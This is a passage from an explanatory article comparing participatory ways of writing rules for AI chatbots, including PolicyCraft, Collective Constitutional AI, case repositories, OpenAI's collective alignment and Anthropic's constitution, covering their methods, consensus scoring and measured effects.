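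The gap is large, but the measure is fairly subjective. Before the two judges discussed their differences, their Cohen's kappa was 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts also accepted every rule that PolicyPad's second model suggested, so some of the novel rules may have come from the model. And novel rules aren't necessarily better. When experts rated another group's policies, there was no significant difference between the two systems in how important they considered the considerations or how much they agreed with them.

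The rules are more specific than a general document could easily be. One group of lawyers wanted the model to answer questions about what a person can do, but to refer the person to a lawyer for questions about what they should do. Another wanted it to ask where the user lives before giving a full answer, because the law depends on location. A mental health group told the model to give crisis contacts with little surrounding text when someone is in serious distress.

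These participants were experts, though, not the people who turn to a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist or a lawyer. Those people might want different rules, and might notice that lawyers stand to gain from a rule that sends users to lawyers. Feng and colleagues present it as a benefit that experts who worry about being replaced can write rules that keep a model from imitating them. Professionals may have good reasons for such rules, but the experts rarely challenged even one another, and a group that included clients would be better able to question the rules.

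### Steering by prompt and by training

One participant in the Botender study expected the bot to learn from votes on its replies, and was surprised when it didn't. The votes only inform the group, and the bot changes when someone rewrites its prompt. PolicyPad similarly puts the draft policy in the model's prompt, and neither system retrains the underlying model.

Steering a model by prompt suits a group that is still deciding on its rules. An edit takes effect at once, anyone can undo it, and each community can have its own version. But the instructions work only where the prompt is present, and the model can misinterpret them or revert to behavior it learned in training. Feng and colleagues chose Meta's Llama 3.3 for PolicyPad partly because Meta had trained little into it beyond basic safety rules, which made the effect of the experts' rules easier to see. The same rules might have less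 effect on a model whose training shaped its behavior more strongly.

Training changes the model itself, so the behavior can carry over to conversations where nobody has supplied the rules. But training is slower and more expensive, and contributors may never see what their suggestions did. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (Feng, 2025), a workshop talk that preceded PolicyPad, criticized projects that collect public input for training because participants usually can't confirm that the outcome matches what they meant.

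Feng and colleagues suggest that developers combine the two methods by trying out a policy in a prompt first and training a model on it only after experts have found the gaps. Neither PolicyPad nor Botender tested the training step, and a rule that works well in a prompt may have different effects once a model has learned it. In a newer proposal, *Living constitutions* (2026), citizens would revise a constitution over repeated rounds, and a national AI model would then be trained to follow it. The proposal uses Denmark as its main example.

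## How does this differ from Collective Constitutional AI and other public input?

In Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier experiment by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, about a thousand Americans voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. Researchers then trained a model on the statements with the broadest support. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe it as, to their knowledge, the first language model trained on principles that came from the public. PolicyCraft's students instead wrote rules for their own use of AI by discussing particular situations and editing one another's drafts.

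### How votes became a constitution

The 1,002 participants in Collective Constitutional AI matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had problems with its data. Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, and they could not discuss the statements with one another.

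Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries. Some removals took judgment. For example, the researchers dropped a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because training a model on a constitution doesn't give it a way to report anything.

Huang and colleagues then ranked the statements by a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike. For each group, it estimates the probability that a random member would agree with a given statement, then multiplies these probabilities together. This experiment had two groups, so the formula was:

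group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the experiment's cutoff of 0.723. The multiplication matters more when the groups disagree. If 95% of one group but only 40% of a group half its size agree with a statement, about 77% of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.38. Since neither probability can be more than 1, a statement could pass only if at least 72.3% of each group supported it.

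The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic was using for its Claude models, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They chose this cutoff because they expected training to be more likely to succeed if the two documents were similar in length, not because they had a view of how much agreement is enough.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but they acknowledge that selecting, merging and rewording left room for their own judgment.

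In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, who researches law and AI at Oxford, calls Collective Constitutional AI a kind of majority rule, because the winning principles also govern the model for people who rejected them. Caputo is right about dissenters within each group, since a statement could pass even if more than a quarter of a group didn't agree with it. But when the two groups disagreed with each other, the statement was dropped, even if the larger group supported it. The model's behavior on that question then depended on its other principles and the rest of its training.

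### What did the public's constitution change?

The researchers used Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI judges candidate answers against a constitution and the model learns from those judgments. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. By their count, the two documents shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

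The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The difference was comparatively large for disability, and one of the public's principles is that responses should be accessible to people with disabilities. The two models were nearly equal in capability. The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad knowledge test, against 72.4% for the other model, and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 85.2%.

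People who chatted with both models did not rate either as significantly more helpful. Their ratings of harm differed by 22 points, which was only just significant. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in its results table, so it is unclear which model did better on harm.

The public's model also reflected Americans' political opinions less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give opinions more often, in line with its principles on impartiality. But it was more likely to answer factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it gave evidence that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

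These differences are consistent with the public's constitution, but the study did not directly measure whether the model followed it. The study also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For instance, the public wanted answers to be clear and concise but also to reflect all sides of a situation, and a model may not be able to do both fully on a complicated subject.

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later tested how well a model followed each principle separately in *C3AI*. They trained a small open model on 58 of Anthropic's principles rather than the public's. A second model compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with the original model's, and chose the answer that better fit each principle. If training had made no difference, each model's answers would have been chosen about half the time.

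The trained model won 63% of the comparisons on avoiding aggression, but only 25% on a principle about putting humanity first. Across all the principles, it won 45.5%, so by this measure it followed them slightly less well than the original model. It generally did better on principles about what to avoid than on those about what to do. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates were negative, and eight of the ten with the lowest were positive.

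If this pattern carries over, it is a problem for the public's constitution, because over half of its principles encourage something desirable. But it may not, because Kyrychenko and colleagues used a different training algorithm from Anthropic's and trained the model on conversations chosen to test harmlessness. If a model learns from these conversations to refuse more requests, it could easily seem less friendly, whatever principles its constitution contains. The study shows that training a model on a principle doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, so this should be tested.

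### How the two methods compare

| | PolicyCraft's classroom study | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules govern | Students' use of AI | An AI's own behavior |
| Who takes part | 68 students in two classes, 32 of them using the full version | 1,002 US adults |
| What they judge | Concrete cases, then whole policies | Short, general statements |
| Whether they can rewrite each other's text | Yes, until the final vote | No |
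| Who finishes the text | The instructors | The researchers |
| How it takes effect | As official course rules | By training a model |
| What the researchers measured | Support for the policies, division in the votes, and ratings of the policies | The model's bias, capabilities and political opinions, and ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness |

In both projects, the people in charge edited the final version. PolicyCraft's instructors asked students for comments on it. For Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues don't report asking participants whether the reworded principles still matched what participants had meant.

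No published study appears to compare the two methods directly, and the separate studies of each can't show which is better because they measured different things. A fair test would have two similar groups write rules for the same chatbot, one by voting on statements and the other by working through cases. Researchers could then ask members of both groups to judge the chatbot's replies under each set of rules.

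PolicyCraft would probably be harder to use with a large group, because it relies on people following each other's edits and arguments, which is much easier with twenty people than with a thousand. On Polis, a thousand strangers can vote without reading every statement. But general statements on Polis can also hide disagreements. Two participants could both support objective answers and still disagree about whether a chatbot should say outright that the moon landing was real. In PolicyCraft, that question would become a case for participants to debate.

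### Should people judge cases or principles?

Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They say they could have shown participants examples of a model's behavior, and suggest that future projects ask people to judge particular cases, citing *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023). *Case Repositories* grew out of the workshops on legal advice that two of PolicyCraft's designers helped run. OpenAI funded the work through a grant program for democratic input to AI.

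The paper proposes building a collection of cases in four steps. Researchers first gather real questions that people might ask a chatbot. One came from the owner of a mobile game company who sells user data and wants a legal strategy. Experts then identify the details that would change what counts as a good answer, such as whether any players are minors. Next, a language model writes versions of the question that vary those details. Finally, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful different kinds of response would be, from refusing to answer to giving specific advice. An AI could consult these judgments when it gets a new question.

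In a 2024 essay, Caputo argues more fully for this approach, comparing it to the way judges rely on past decisions. He mainly argues that a principle such as "be just" gives a model very little guidance, because the model has to infer what "just" means from its training data. A set of decisions that people consider just makes the word's meaning more definite, and should make the model's behavior easier to predict. Caputo discloses that he has begun working with the team behind the case repository since writing the essay.

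Cases also let people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reason. Caputo takes this idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls such results "incompletely theorized agreements". In PolicyCraft's example of Min, who uses AI to correct her English grammar, one student might allow it out of fairness to non-native speakers, and another because the assignment doesn't test grammar.

One objection is that somebody still has to choose the cases. Feng and colleagues propose a process in which experts decide which details to vary. Caputo argues that this excludes other perspectives before the public judges anything. If no lawyer mentions that the person asking can't afford a lawyer, the public may never get to say whether that should change the answer. He suggests letting the public choose principles first, through something like Collective Constitutional AI, and then having a language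 model generate cases from them. PolicyCraft lets any member add a case, but it misses situations that nobody in the group thinks of. In Botender, a language model wrote most of the cases. Botender's designers told the model which kinds of flaw to look for, and this shaped what people discussed.

Extending a judgment to new situations is harder. Suppose people agree that a chatbot shouldn't help a 15-year-old get around a website's age limit. A model could learn to be careful with teenagers, or to refuse to help anyone evade a website's rules. More cases could show which rule people meant, but there will always be other differences to consider. Caputo accepts that nobody can fully predict how a model will extend a set of cases, and that covering nearly every possibility would be impractical.

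This objection is weaker against PolicyCraft because members use cases to revise a written rule. For instance, other students can read the class's revised brainstorming policy to see what to take from Alex's case, although they still have to interpret the policy.

Cases therefore seem more useful for testing and clarifying principles than for replacing them. Feng and colleagues also present their repository as a complement to constitutions, and Caputo recommends adding people's decisions about cases to Constitutional AI. Neither tests whether a model guided by cases behaves better than one guided by principles alone.

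### Reasons and lasting disagreements

People can infer the wrong principle from a choice between two answers. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In both possible replies, the chatbot says it doesn't understand and asks for clarification. The person judging them preferred the longer one and explained in writing that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the concern in English. Without that explanation, the choice might suggest a principle in favor of detail.

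Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn such explanations into candidate principles, and added others from a survey about the values people want AI to follow. They compared the resulting constitution with one based only on people's choices. Of 51 people who saw both, 41 preferred the first for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States.

The comparison can't show how much of this was due to the written reasons, because only the new constitution drew on the survey of values. Many of those who preferred it mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, which came up more often in the survey than in the explanations. The researchers also stress that their method only produces a candidate constitution, which the people it affects should discuss and ratify. PolicyCraft also collects reasons, but its members read them and revise the policy themselves.

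*Living constitutions* (2026) addresses the disagreements that remain after discussion. It proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include a main version and at least one minority version, along with who supported each and why. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement is about values, persists after informed discussion, and divides groups rather than just individuals.

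Under group-aware consensus, a statement that divides the groups is left out of the constitution. In PolicyCraft, the losing side's reasons stay visible in the discussion, but the adopted policy has only one wording. Recording the minority's version too would let later members return to it and see whether the same group kept losing. The proposal leaves developers to decide what a model should do. They could have it present several views, follow the main version by default, or refer the question to a person.

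The paper tests the process only in a simulation with 1,000 imaginary citizens and a committee of 50. The process worked reliably until more than 55% of the citizens were trying to get harmful provisions adopted. But developers held half of the committee's seats, and the simulation assumed they were all honest, so it didn't test what would happen if developers were dishonest.

### What do OpenAI and Anthropic do with public input?

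For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), more than 1,000 people in 19 countries judged concrete examples of AI behavior. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the company's Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

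The 80% figure partly depends on how the model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. The company also chose the prompts, and participants judged each one without considering wider effects, such as whether a permissive rule could enable large-scale political manipulation.

Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. These participants had concrete examples, which Collective Constitutional AI lacked, but they didn't read or edit the rules. PolicyCraft gives participants concrete examples and lets them edit the rules, so people who object to an outcome can see which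 sentence caused it and try to fix it.

When OpenAI released an earlier version of the Spec, it said it wanted to consider much broader public input in the future. In a later explanation of its approach, OpenAI says it is investing in ways for the public to give feedback, including collective alignment, so that people keep control over how AI behaves. Neither statement commits the company to adopting what the public asks for.

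Anthropic has mostly consulted experts and particular communities. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which replaced a list of separate principles with a long explanation of the company's aims and reasons. Anthropic said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, and hoped an external community would eventually critique such documents. The *Claude's Constitution* page describes the text as Anthropic's own intentions for Claude.

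In May 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reported discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these conversations might inform the constitution, and plans to talk to more groups, including legal scholars and civic institutions. Nearly 81,000 Claude users have also told Anthropic how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it, according to its *Societal Impacts* page, which says the team's research informs changes to Claude's behavior. Neither page describes a public vote on the constitution's text.

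The new format would also make it harder to repeat the 2023 experiment, because people can't easily vote on a long, connected argument one sentence at a time. The 2023 constitution drew on outside sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the new one relies on Anthropic's own reasoning. *Living constitutions* argues that this change weakens the constitution's link to the people who use Claude. Cases could still be useful for gathering public input, since people can judge a reply from Claude without reading the whole document. Anthropic would still decide what to do with their judgments, and an article in Lawfare says it remains to be seen whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have meaningful authority to change it.
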